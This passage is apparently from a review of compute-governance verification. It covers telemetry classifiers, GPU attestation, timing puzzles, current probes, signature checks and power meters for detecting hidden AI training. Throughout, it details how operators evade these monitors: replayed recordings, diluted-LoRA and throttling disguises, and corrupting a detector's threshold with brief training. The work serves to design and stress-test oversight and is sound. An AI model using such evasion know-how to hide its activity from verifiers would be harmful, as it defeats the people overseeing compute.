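$$P\big(s(x')>\tau\mid\text{violation}\big)=P\big(s(x)>\tau\mid\text{honest work}\big)=F(\tau).$$

If the operator replays a recording of permitted work, the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate, whatever the classifier, and the area under the ROC curve becomes 0.5. For Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, the detection rate would be 3.06 per cent. An operator with a copy of the classifier could do better by choosing a recording that it knew would pass. Retraining the classifier cannot help, because the recording contains no trace of the hidden work. Replay also leaves the hidden training running at full speed, whereas disguising the training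 usually slows it down.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and make their results conditional on hardware that protects and signs the readings. Telemetry may still be useful before such hardware exists. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes that publicly funded computing centres publish labelled readings from their own training runs, starting with a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, which researchers could use to test classifiers at a realistic scale. The paper concedes that the operators who would volunteer are not the ones people are worried about.

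An independent measurement can make forgery harder. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For undisguised work, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. The plug also measured power that the GPU's counters missed. Four of the disguises kept the main processor so busy that the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

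Rahman has since sought funding for a version of the classifier that does not rely on the chip's own readings. In his Manifund proposal, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, he explains that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software, or in any operating system running beside the workload, could let an evader feed false telemetry to the existing classifier. The equipment he wants to buy includes a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a coil for measuring current.

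## Hardware roots of trust and measurement without them

Rahman and Tajdari say their detection rates hold only if hardware stops an operator from faking the telemetry, and they list three guarantees such hardware would have to provide.

### Three guarantees

The monitoring program must read the chip's counters through a path that the operator cannot tamper with, such as an isolated part of the GPU's firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). Otherwise, an operator who controls the driver can make it return any numbers the operator chooses.

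The chip must also sign the readings with a key that never leaves the hardware. Otherwise, someone between the chip and the verifier could substitute readings from a permitted job. Each report needs a fresh random number from the verifier so that replays can be detected. Each chip needs its own key, or an idle chip could sign for a busy one.

Finally, the monitoring software must start through secure boot, in which the hardware checks the signature on each piece of software before running it. Otherwise, the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference. If the classifier runs on the verifier's own computers, only the small program that collects the readings needs this protection. But then detailed readings have to leave the data centre, which a government might not allow.

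The three guarantees are of little use separately. If the operator can tamper with the read path, the chip will sign forged readings, and the signatures will pass the verifier's check. Even together, the guarantees do not prevent laundering.

### Attestation on current chips

The nearest thing on the market is confidential computing, which lets a customer run programs on someone else's server without the owner being able to read or change them. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation.

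*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a GPU starts up in confidential computing mode. A root of trust on the chip establishes the GPU's identity with a key fused into the hardware. The GPU loads only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, which an AMD or Intel processor isolates from the server owner's software. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware then set up a shared secret key to encrypt the messages between them.

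The customer can now ask for evidence. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an Intel processor supplies a signed measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch, and the GPU supplies its own attestation report. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of evidence is verified.

If the monitoring program is part of the software that the processor measures, a verifier can check that the right version started. But this evidence describes the system's configuration, not the work it did afterwards. Monfared and colleagues note that confidential mode does not guarantee any accounting of resource use.

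Full confidential mode also makes a GPU harder to monitor. It disables the detailed performance counters that developers use for profiling, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A verifier would want them for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does not need those counters, but a more powerful monitor might.

Speed is not a major obstacle to using confidential mode. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed in this mode. Serving language models was 13 to 27 per cent slower because of encrypted transfers between the CPU and the GPU, but changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss in their main test. These results come mostly from single runs on a borrowed machine, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

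### What the threat model leaves out

NVIDIA designed confidential mode to withstand software attacks, basic physical attacks, replayed data and attempts to load old software. Its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. These exclusions may be acceptable to a cloud customer who worries about a dishonest employee or a hacked server. But an operator under verification owns the building, has the chips to itself for months and can switch them off at any time.

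The verifier can respond to denial of service by treating a silent chip as a possible violation, although chips also fail for innocent reasons. Physical attacks are harder to handle, and researchers showed in 2025 that low-cost ones could defeat confidential computing systems. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. Since NVIDIA's scheme relies on AMD and Intel processors, a weakness in those processors also undermines what the verifier learns about the GPU.

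For large training runs, the verifier also needs to know which chips are working together. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it and supports confidential groups of up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran such groups on a B300 server and found that a customer could check each GPU's attestation report, but not the software that configures the switches between the GPUs or the routing tables for traffic between them, both of which the server's owner controls. Frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers, and Yin and Wang did not test the network connections between servers.

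The verifier must also trust the manufacturer. In an independent investigation of the system, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe proprietary components and undocumented functions. A government that distrusts the United States may not accept evidence that depends on an American company's key and firmware, especially if it cannot inspect the design.

### Proposals for stronger hardware

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a meter inside a protected part of the chip that would count something like clock cycles. The chip would sign the total. Multiplying that total by the most operations the chip can perform per cycle gives an upper limit on its computation, which an operator can't reduce by making training look like inference. But the meter counts honest inference too, so it would show how much computation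 the chip could have done, but not what kind.

O'Gara and colleagues also consider limits on how many chips can connect to one another, checks on a chip's location, and licences that expire after a set amount of work. Connection limits could fail if the operator compromised just a few chips, because those chips could pass training updates between groups meant to be separate.

All of these mechanisms need protection against the chip's owner. Much existing work on tamper-resistant hardware concerns smart cards and small controllers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release heat while still keeping attackers out. The enclosure's tamper sensors must also rarely trigger on ordinary wear or maintenance. At one false alarm per chip every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost three a day. If each alarm wiped a chip's keys, that could seriously disrupt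 training.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and all of the AI chip's data and instructions would pass through it. The guarantee processor could certify that a training run stayed below a size limit without revealing its exact size, or block work that broke an agreed rule. If someone opened the enclosure, the system would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the AI chip. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it. Unlike a secret telemetry classifier, it is meant to remain secure after the operator has studied it.

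Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the full design to take several years. Early versions might use a modified network card as the guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware or software alone, which would be weaker but could cover chips that operators already own. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, so a design built only into new chips would leave a gap in coverage of at least that long after production began.

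Little of this appears to have reached the market by late 2026. The main advance was Blackwell's support for confidential computing across several GPUs, which was not available when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 and which ordinary cloud customers also want. But Monfared and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that commercial GPUs still had no trustworthy way to monitor usage, and later that year Rahman and Tajdari left open whether anyone could build the hardware their classifier needs.

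### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Designs that record a cluster's network traffic also aim to avoid relying on processors that both sides must trust. Monfared and colleagues instead test the GPU directly, assuming that the cheater may control both it and its host computer. The verifier sends a puzzle containing fresh random numbers and times the answer on its own clock. A correct answer shows that somebody did the work. If it also arrives quickly, it probably came from a powerful GPU that was running little else.

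They developed four measurements, each of which tests a different part of the chip. In the hash puzzle, the GPU tries inputs to a cryptographic function until one gives a sufficiently small output. The function needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to hand the puzzle to a cheaper processor. If the chip makes $R$ attempts per second and each succeeds with probability $p$, the average time to a solution is

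$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{Rp}.$$

A program that takes half the chip's capacity would halve $R$ and double the average time. On a T4, an older data-centre GPU, the answers slowed when Monfared and colleagues ran a language model using about 2 GB of memory, and slowed further with one using 9 GB. But the time to solve a single puzzle varies widely, with a standard deviation as large as its average. The verifier would need about 1,200 solutions to detect a 10 per cent slowdown with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real slowdown.

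The matrix puzzle targets the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The GPU multiplies two random matrices $A$ and $B$ and returns the product $C$. The verifier checks it without repeating the multiplication, by choosing a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and testing whether

$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

A wrong matrix product passes each test at most half the time, so it passes all five tests that Monfared and colleagues used at most about 3 per cent of the time. For their matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, the five tests take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. Ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds, so the verifier must either allow small differences or require exact whole-number arithmetic. On an H100, larger language models slowed the answers more.

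The delay puzzle sets a minimum time for an answer. The GPU starts with a number $g$ and squares it $m$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N$:

$$y=g^{2^m} \bmod N.$$

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain. Anyone who knows the prime factors of $N$ has a shortcut, so the operator must not know them. To check the answer, the verifier uses a prime $q$ that both sides derive from the puzzle. The GPU writes $2^m=qa+r$, where $r$ is now the remainder after dividing by $q$, and sends $\pi=g^a \bmod N$. The verifier then confirms that

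$$\pi^q g^r \equiv g^{qa+r} \equiv y \pmod N,$$

which takes far less work than $m$ squarings. Monfared and colleagues ran 256 chains at once on a T4 to occupy its general-purpose cores. The times varied much less than for the hash puzzle, so the verifier would need fewer repetitions.

The memory check, by contrast, doesn't keep the chip busy. The verifier fills part of the GPU's fast memory with random data, then asks at an unpredictable moment for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to free up space, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 with 60 GB of random data, this added over 350 milliseconds to the response, based on 550 measurements. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model at the same time pushed some of the data out of fast memory and noticeably delayed the answer.

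Monfared and colleagues chose the wait before each check at random, up to two minutes. If an operator moved the data out for the first 30 seconds after every check, the next check would catch the operator a quarter of the time, and ten checks would do so at least once 94 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the delay from moving the data is always recognisable. If the delay grows in proportion to the data moved, moving only 10 GB would add about 60 milliseconds, which might be harder to distinguish from ordinary network delays.

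### How much the measurements rule out

The three compute puzzles limit hidden work only by using up the chip. If they occupy a fraction $u$ of its capacity, they leave at most $1-u$ for everything else. To keep hidden compute below 5 per cent, the verifier would have to fill the other 95 per cent with puzzles. This could work for a chip that the operator has declared idle, although it would waste a lot of electricity, but not for one that is serving customers. In ten-minute tests alongside language models, Monfared and colleagues found that continuous puzzles increased power use, and that the hash and delay puzzles noticeably reduced the models' output.

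Lighter puzzles would interfere less, but the verifier would then have to work out why an answer was slow. Honest inference also slows the answers, and the experiments tested only language model inference, so they show that the puzzles can detect a busy chip but not that they can distinguish training from permitted work. If puzzles came only occasionally, an operator could also pause hidden work whenever one arrived.

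The memory check had a negligible effect on power use and the language model's speed, but it reserves most of the chip's memory. An 80 GB H100 would have only 20 GB left, too little for many models customers might want to run. The limited memory also restricts hidden training on a single chip, but less so across a cluster. Ten thousand such chips would have 200 TB left in total, enough for 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. Training with so little memory per chip would require more communication and would probably be slower, but the check alone does not rule it out.

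Monfared and colleagues present these as statistical indicators, not as proof of what a chip has done. They leave formal thresholds for later work and do not measure false alarms or missed violations. They tested individual GPUs, not clusters, and none of their operators tried to cheat the way Rahman and Tajdari's evaders did.

Even a perfect answer does not prove that the declared chip produced it. GPU models round calculations slightly differently, and Monfared and colleagues use this to detect answers from a different GPU model. They accept that another GPU of the same model would pass. An operator gains little by having a spare GPU answer for a declared one if it could simply train on the spare. But one spare might answer for many declared chips if the verifier gave them all the same data or tested them one at a time, so the verifier should give each chip different data and test them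 all at once.

Puzzles sent to declared chips cannot reveal work on hardware the verifier does not know about. FlexHEG has the same gap, since it can only govern chips that contain it. Petrie and colleagues, like Rahman, would rely partly on chip registers and whistleblowers to close the gap. They would also monitor the factories that make advanced chips, and use inspections and intelligence to find any chips missing from the register.

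## A current probe owned by the verifier

A verifier can bypass the operator's software by measuring the current supplied to the chip with its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp tried this in 2026 on an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a plug-in data-centre GPU, as did Kimpson the same year. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier to recognise training from the current, while Kimpson tested whether the current matched recordings of the work the operator had declared.

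### How the probe works

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. When the current $I$ in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and induces a voltage in the coil:

$$v(t)=M\,\frac{dI}{dt},$$

where $M$ depends on the coil's geometry. A circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the shape of the current, and a digitiser records the result. A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe registers fluctuations but not the average. The model in both studies responds only above 34 Hz, which means it cannot measure how much energy a job used.

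The operator can still influence the reading, but only by changing what the chip does. To replay an honest trace, the operator would have to make the chip draw the same current again, which would leave it less capacity for hidden work.

The verifier also has to protect the probe. Kimpson assumes the operator cannot touch it. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables or unmetered generators. Even an untouched probe misses some current, because the card also draws power through the slot it plugs into. Many large clusters use GPU modules that mount on a shared board and have no separate cable to clamp. Baker and colleagues note that precise readings from individual chips might require redesigning the server to put a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

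### Recognising training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work at about 10 million samples a second. They recorded 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. The remaining traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

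Their classifier is a two-stage random forest, like Rahman and Tajdari's, that uses 30 features of each trace. None of the features depends on the signal's overall strength, and most describe how much of the fluctuation is slow and how much is fast. On models left out of its training, the classifier was 97 per cent accurate, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training". Its macro-averaged F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives and weights the three classes equally, was 0.955.

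The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. The chip probably spends this phase waiting for memory, so the current fluctuates less and more slowly than in the forward and backward passes. Almost all the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still 94.6 per cent when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so a cheaper digitiser might be enough.

They recorded inference only as forward passes over a batch of text, similar to prefill, with the same batch size as in training. This isolates the effect of training but leaves out decode, which occupies much of a real service's time. They also made sure every training trace contained a complete optimiser update. A training job with long gaps between updates would produce many five-second windows without one, and the results do not show how well the classifier would recognise those.

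### Four kinds of disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to make training look like inference. They recorded 680 more traces, ten for each model under each of four strategies:

- The chunked optimiser splits the update into pieces and puts inference between them.
- Throttling slows the training down.
- Dilution mixes training steps with decoy inference.
- Diluted LoRA hides small LoRA updates among much more inference.

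The table shows how often two versions of the classifier recognised the disguised training. The first had trained only on ordinary work, and the second had also trained on the other three disguises. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals from resampling the 17 models. The last column gives the loss of training throughput compared with full fine-tuning, across the four models with a listed figure.

| Strategy | Trained on ordinary work (%) | Trained on the other disguises (%) | Throughput lost (%) |
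|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked optimiser | 100 | 100 | 28.1–55.8 |
| Throttling | 74–92 | 100 | 39.1–41.7 |
| Dilution | 80–100 | 99–100 | 48.1–56.2 |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74 | 48–88 | 33.8–69.3 |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule | 90–100 | 98–100 | 33.8–69.3 |

A loss of 28.1 per cent means the operator needs about 1.4 times as many chip-hours to process the same training text, and a loss of 69.3 per cent means about 3.3 times as many. The true overhead of diluted LoRA is higher for an operator who only wanted LoRA, since undisguised LoRA runs much faster than full fine-tuning, and lower for an operator who can use real customers' requests as decoys.

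Diluted LoRA was hard to detect because the update takes up only about 1 per cent of the five seconds, while most of the classifier's features describe the whole trace. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a brief dip in the current. They measured the current's strength $e$ in half-millisecond frames, smoothed it over 20 milliseconds to get $\bar e_{20}$, and calculated

$$\text{dip}=1-\frac{\min_t \bar e_{20}(t)}{\operatorname{median}(e)}.$$

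A flat trace scores near 0, and diluted LoRA typically scored about 0.68. The rule relabels a trace as training if the dip exceeds a threshold (between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the classifier version) and more than half of the signal's power at that moment lies below 10 kHz. The second condition is needed because an idle chip can also produce a dip, but with faster noise.

Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that the rule would not relabel any ordinary inference or non-AI trace in their collection. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added false alarms. The 98 per cent is also a different kind of result from the rest of that column, because they designed the rule after seeing this disguise defeat the classifier. None of the disguises was an attempt to evade the rule.

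They suggest that the probe's faster sampling makes these evasions substantially harder than they are against telemetry. But the comparison is biased in the probe's favour, because the evader in the telemetry contest tuned its diluted LoRA against the classifier's internals.

### Examples of violations or recordings of permitted work

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to use signals like these. In the one they treat as the default, the verifier runs permitted and forbidden workloads on its own chips and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier then has to work on another country's chips, which may run different software and models and may even have a different design. The other country also has many ways to fool it. For example, if training kept a chip 40 per cent busy and inference 20 per cent, slowing training to match inference would double its cost, which a determined state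 might accept.

The alternative is to record the operator's own permitted work. Inspectors get temporary access to the code and confirm that a chip is running a permitted task, such as inference on a particular model. They take readings at the same time, and if later readings differ, they can ask to look at the code again. The operator can use harmless data during the recording, because a model probably produces much the same signal whether it answers questions about sport or about cybersecurity.

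This leaves a cheater a much smaller target to hit, but inspectors who see the code learn secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might have to live on site for a time with restricted communication home. Their report leaves open how stable the signatures would be, how finely to define a workload, whether the signatures are specific enough, and how often inspectors could investigate an alarm.

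Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead run the permitted work on similar hardware of its own. The operator then could not slip training into the recordings, but the signatures would have to carry over from one chip to another. They warn that this approach may also be vulnerable to backdoored hardware.

### Kimpson's signature check

Kimpson was the first to test a signature check on signals measured outside the chip. The test used 23.4 hours of current recordings from 62 runs, sampled about 200,000 times a second. Continuous recordings matter because a verifier may watch a chip for hours while the hidden training lasts seconds. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The other recordings covered honest training, non-AI programs and five kinds of evasion. Time-sharing alternates the chip between training and inference, while co-location runs both at once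 as separate processes. The other three changed the timing of the training steps, added padding or lowered the chip's power limit.

The detector is an isolation forest, which builds many trees that divide its examples at random. An unusual window of current ends up alone after only a few divisions. If $h(x)$ is the average number of divisions for window $x$ and $c$ is the average expected for ordinary data, the score is

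$$s(x)=2^{-h(x)/c}.$$

A window that takes the usual number of divisions scores 0.5, and a higher score means the window is less like the declared work. Kimpson built the forest from 680 five-second windows of decode, prefill and idle. For the alarm threshold, Kimpson used a separate set of 340 windows, half decode and half idle, and chose 0.629, the score that 5 per cent of them exceeded. These two sets make up the reference, and neither contained any training.

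The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in each of the other evasion groups. On a separate test day, it also flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle windows. In the hardest run to distinguish, training and inference shared the chip about equally and neither paused. Its lowest score was 0.658, not far above the threshold.

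On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of time-shared training, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The recordings cut four short, and the monitor caught the other 188. It scores an overlapping window every second, so it can collect the three flags it needs for an alarm within a few seconds. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. That figure excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on, which Kimpson counted as caught because the monitor seldom flagged the gaps between episodes. None of the episodes used co-located training, so the monitor's speed against it is unknown.

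For comparison, Kimpson trained a random forest on the same GPU with labelled examples of training. It also caught all 188 episodes and all of the co-located windows. It was weaker against training with altered timing, flagging 76 per cent of windows in the worst run. It also raised three false alarms in half an hour of decode, while the signature check raised none. Its threshold was fragile because almost all of the declared windows had scored exactly zero. This set the threshold to zero, so a window that looked like AI work could be flagged if one of the 500 trees voted for training.

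A classifier does best when it is trained on recordings from the GPU it monitors. Kimpson also built two forests from Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces and tested them on the new recordings. The one trained only on ordinary work missed every window of the hardest co-located run. The one also trained on disguises caught that run but labelled all the declared prefill as training. Part of this may come from differences in the equipment, since Kimpson's version of the method reached 91 per cent accuracy, not 97, on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data. Still, a verifier could not have predicted which of the two mistakes a classifier would make on someone else's chip.

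### Loud and silent failures

The signature check has no use for examples of forbidden work, but it depends completely on the reference. Kimpson altered the reference to see what would happen if it was incomplete:

| Forest built from | Threshold set from | Threshold | Co-located training flagged | Monitor on declared idle time | Hidden episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | One alarm in 8.35 hours | All 188 caught |
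| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | In alarm 99.97% of the time | 164 of 188 began during an alarm |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | No alarms | All 188 missed |

In the second row, the inspectors forgot to record idle time, so the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip is idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the monitor is useless but the fault is obvious.

The third row shows a silent failure. The forest has no examples of idle time, so idle windows score very high. The threshold set does include idle windows, so the threshold rises until most of them pass. Training scores lower than idle here, so it passes too. The monitor then raises no alarms on declared work, just as a working monitor would. This can happen without any cheating if the inspectors use slightly different lists of workloads for the two halves of the reference.

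An operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the inspectors record. The calculation shows how little training this takes. The rule leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of the threshold set above the threshold. With 340 windows and $\alpha = 5$ per cent, that is 17 windows. Suppose the operator slips in $k$ windows of training that score higher than the declared work. Training fills the whole allowance when

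$$k\ge\alpha(340+k),\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ge\frac{340\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}=17.9.$$

Eighteen windows, or 90 seconds of training in a recording of about half an hour, therefore raise the threshold from the range of declared work to the training scores. In Kimpson's test, detection of the hardest co-located run fell from 100 per cent to zero at this point.

The formula also gives 4 windows for a 1 per cent setting and 38 for a 10 per cent setting, matching Kimpson's measurements. A verifier who chooses the 1 per cent setting to reduce false alarms therefore makes the reference easier to corrupt, since 20 seconds of training are enough. With a longer recording, the operator would have to hide more training, but the necessary share would stay the same.

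Corrupting the forest itself is harder. Kimpson added 50 windows of honest training to the 680 declared ones, making up 7 per cent of the total. The monitor then flagged no windows of a full fine-tuning run but still flagged every window of LoRA. Median detection of the hardest co-located run reached zero only when training made up about 60 per cent of the forest's examples.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 types of detector on data from a water treatment testbed. They found isolation forests relatively stable when up to about 9 per cent of the supposedly normal examples were attacks. But they always set the alarm threshold on clean, labelled data that included known attacks, so their result concerns only the forest, whereas the 90 seconds in Kimpson's test corrupted the threshold. A GPU verifier would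 need to protect both the forest's examples and the threshold recordings, and might do best to guard the threshold recordings most closely.

### Testing the monitor with known training

The verifier can expose a silent failure like the one in the last row of the table by staging a stretch of training as a positive control. The working monitor flagged 100 per cent of honest training, and the one that failed silently flagged 0.17 per cent.

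The same control would have missed the 90 seconds of corruption. With those 18 windows in the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of honest training but none of the hardest co-located run. Training that has the chip to itself looks so different from declared inference that it scores well above even a raised threshold, while training mixed with inference scores lower and falls below it. A positive control therefore has to resemble the declared work about as closely as the hidden training would.

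This brings back part of the problem that the signature check was meant to avoid. The verifier can build the monitor without examples of evasion but needs them to test it, and has to guess how subtle an operator's disguise could be. The verifier could reasonably run a series of controls in which training takes a smaller and smaller share of the chip. This would show roughly where the monitor stops working, at least for that kind of disguise.

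Even with controls, the recordings need to be made carefully. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness them under conditions that prevent the operator from training, then test the monitor on declared work kept out of the reference. Inspectors should also record on several days. In one test, a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run.

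Results for idle time were less stable than for decode. The check flagged 9 per cent of the idle windows used to set the threshold but only 0.1 per cent of those on the test day. The digitiser had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record properly, and these appear in recordings as false lower frequencies. This barely affected training recordings, but in idle recordings the false signal could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one. A different digitiser might therefore have given a different threshold.

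### The golden warhead

Nuclear arms inspectors face a version of the same problem when they want to confirm that an object is a warhead before its owner dismantles it. They can check for general properties, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium (the attribute method), or compare the object's radiation with that of a warhead already known to be real (the template method).

Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) explain in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* why attributes are easier to fool than templates. Warhead designs vary so much that a range wide enough to include all of them may also admit a fake. A GPU classifier has a similar weakness because it has to accept every kind of permitted work. A template can be much stricter because it describes one type of warhead, and the two sides don't have to negotiate acceptable values for each property.

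But a template is useful only if it came from a genuine warhead. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, call establishing this the method's most fundamental challenge. They propose picking the reference item, the "golden warhead", at random from the weapons a country has deployed, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to fill them with fakes. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, also rely on this kind of context. However, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) says that a complete solution would need classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile, and leaves the question open.

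Random selection helps less with GPUs than with warheads, because a chip can train a model while serving real customers, whereas a warhead taken from a missile can't be both real and fake. Hidden training could run during any period the inspectors chose, so choosing the period at random would expose only an operator who trained some of the time. Inspectors would have to control what runs on the chip during the recording, which is why Scher and Thiergart want them to see the code.

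Keeping the reference safe afterwards is probably easier. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), Glaser, Barak and colleagues propose storing a warhead's template on a punched card and publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the card. The owner can still keep the template secret because the hash does not reveal it. A GPU verifier could publish a hash of the reference to assure the operator that nobody had changed the recordings to deliberately cause a false alarm.

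Measurements could also expose operators' secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a neural network's structure and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. Kowitt and colleagues dealt with a similar risk by building a detector circuit from about 500 simple components, each large enough for inspectors to check. The circuit discards every signal outside a few agreed windows before anything can record it. A GPU probe could use a similar filter that passes only slow fluctuations, since Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy at low sampling rates. However, nobody has shown that these slow fluctuations are safe to share.

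### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means that the chip did something its operator had not declared, which may or may not have been training. In Kimpson's recordings, hidden training, honest training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score did not mean the work was more likely to be training. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while the classifier did not flag it. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that performed the training steps but discarded the updates, and so produced no new model.

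Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses from mildest to most severe. The verifier can ask for an explanation, inspect one site or group of chips more closely, or ask to see more of the operator's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch the chips off during the investigation.

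Such a system can work only if alarms are rare. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle time. The monitor covered only 0.475 hours of decode and no prefill on the test day. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate $F$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is $e^{-0.475F}$, which stays above 5 per cent for any rate up to

$$F=\frac{\ln 20}{0.475}\approx 6.3.$$

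Seeing no alarms on decode is therefore compatible with a rate of about 150 alarms a day from each busy chip. The real rate could be far lower, but the study's recordings are too short to show it.

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on a single GPU, so the test left out the communication between chips in a frontier training run. Nobody has tested one probe on several GPUs at once. A rig that Rahman proposed on Manifund would have six consumer GPUs, far fewer than a data centre. The declared work in Kimpson's test was also unusually simple. An operator that serves many models with varying demand would have to declare and record each type of work, and could need a new inspection whenever it added a type. Kimpson did not test how this burden would grow.

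The near-perfect detection rates were measured on disguises that had not been tuned to lower the forest's score. The recordings contain no diluted LoRA, the disguise that hurt the classifiers' performance most. Diluted LoRA might be especially hard for a signature check to catch, because the chip spends nearly all of its time on inference. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility that an operator could condense a workload into fewer chip-hours without changing its signature. The verifier would then see the signature it expected, while the operator gained chip time that the verifier had not accounted for.

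## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Unlike a Rogowski coil, a power meter shows how much energy a job used. Every arithmetic operation uses energy, so if a verifier knew how much the declared work should take, any excess would point to hidden compute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much hidden compute could escape such a check. In their worst case, an NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU could perform more hidden operations than it could if it spent all its time on the declared kind of arithmetic.

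Their model gives the verifier a perfectly accurate meter that the operator can't tamper with, and assumes another check has already confirmed that the declared work ran. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed and what the chip does when idle.

### Why power does not reveal the number of operations

The model splits the chip's power into two parts:

$$P=rF+P_0.$$

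$F$ is now operations per second, not the false-alarm rate, and $r$ is the energy per operation. $P_0$ is the overhead power, which covers leakage, cooling and anything else the chip draws regardless of the arithmetic.

The energy per operation depends on how transistors work. A circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, and the amount grows with its capacitance $C$ and the square of the supply voltage $V$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the capacitance switches in each clock cycle and the chip completes $n$ operations per cycle, then

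$$r=\frac{\alpha C V^2}{n}.$$

Clock speed cancels out, because a chip running at a faster clock does more operations and uses proportionally more power. It still matters indirectly, since a chip usually needs a higher voltage to run faster.

The operator can influence every quantity in this formula. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured three of the effects on an A100 and took the fourth from general knowledge of chips:

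| What the operator can change | Why it matters | Ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | Longer numbers use more circuitry | 13.5 |
| Values being multiplied | Bits that stay the same cause little switching | 1.88 |
| Location of the data | Fetching from main memory costs more than from the chip's cache | 1.04 |
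| Supply voltage | Energy grows with its square | About 1.5 (estimate) |

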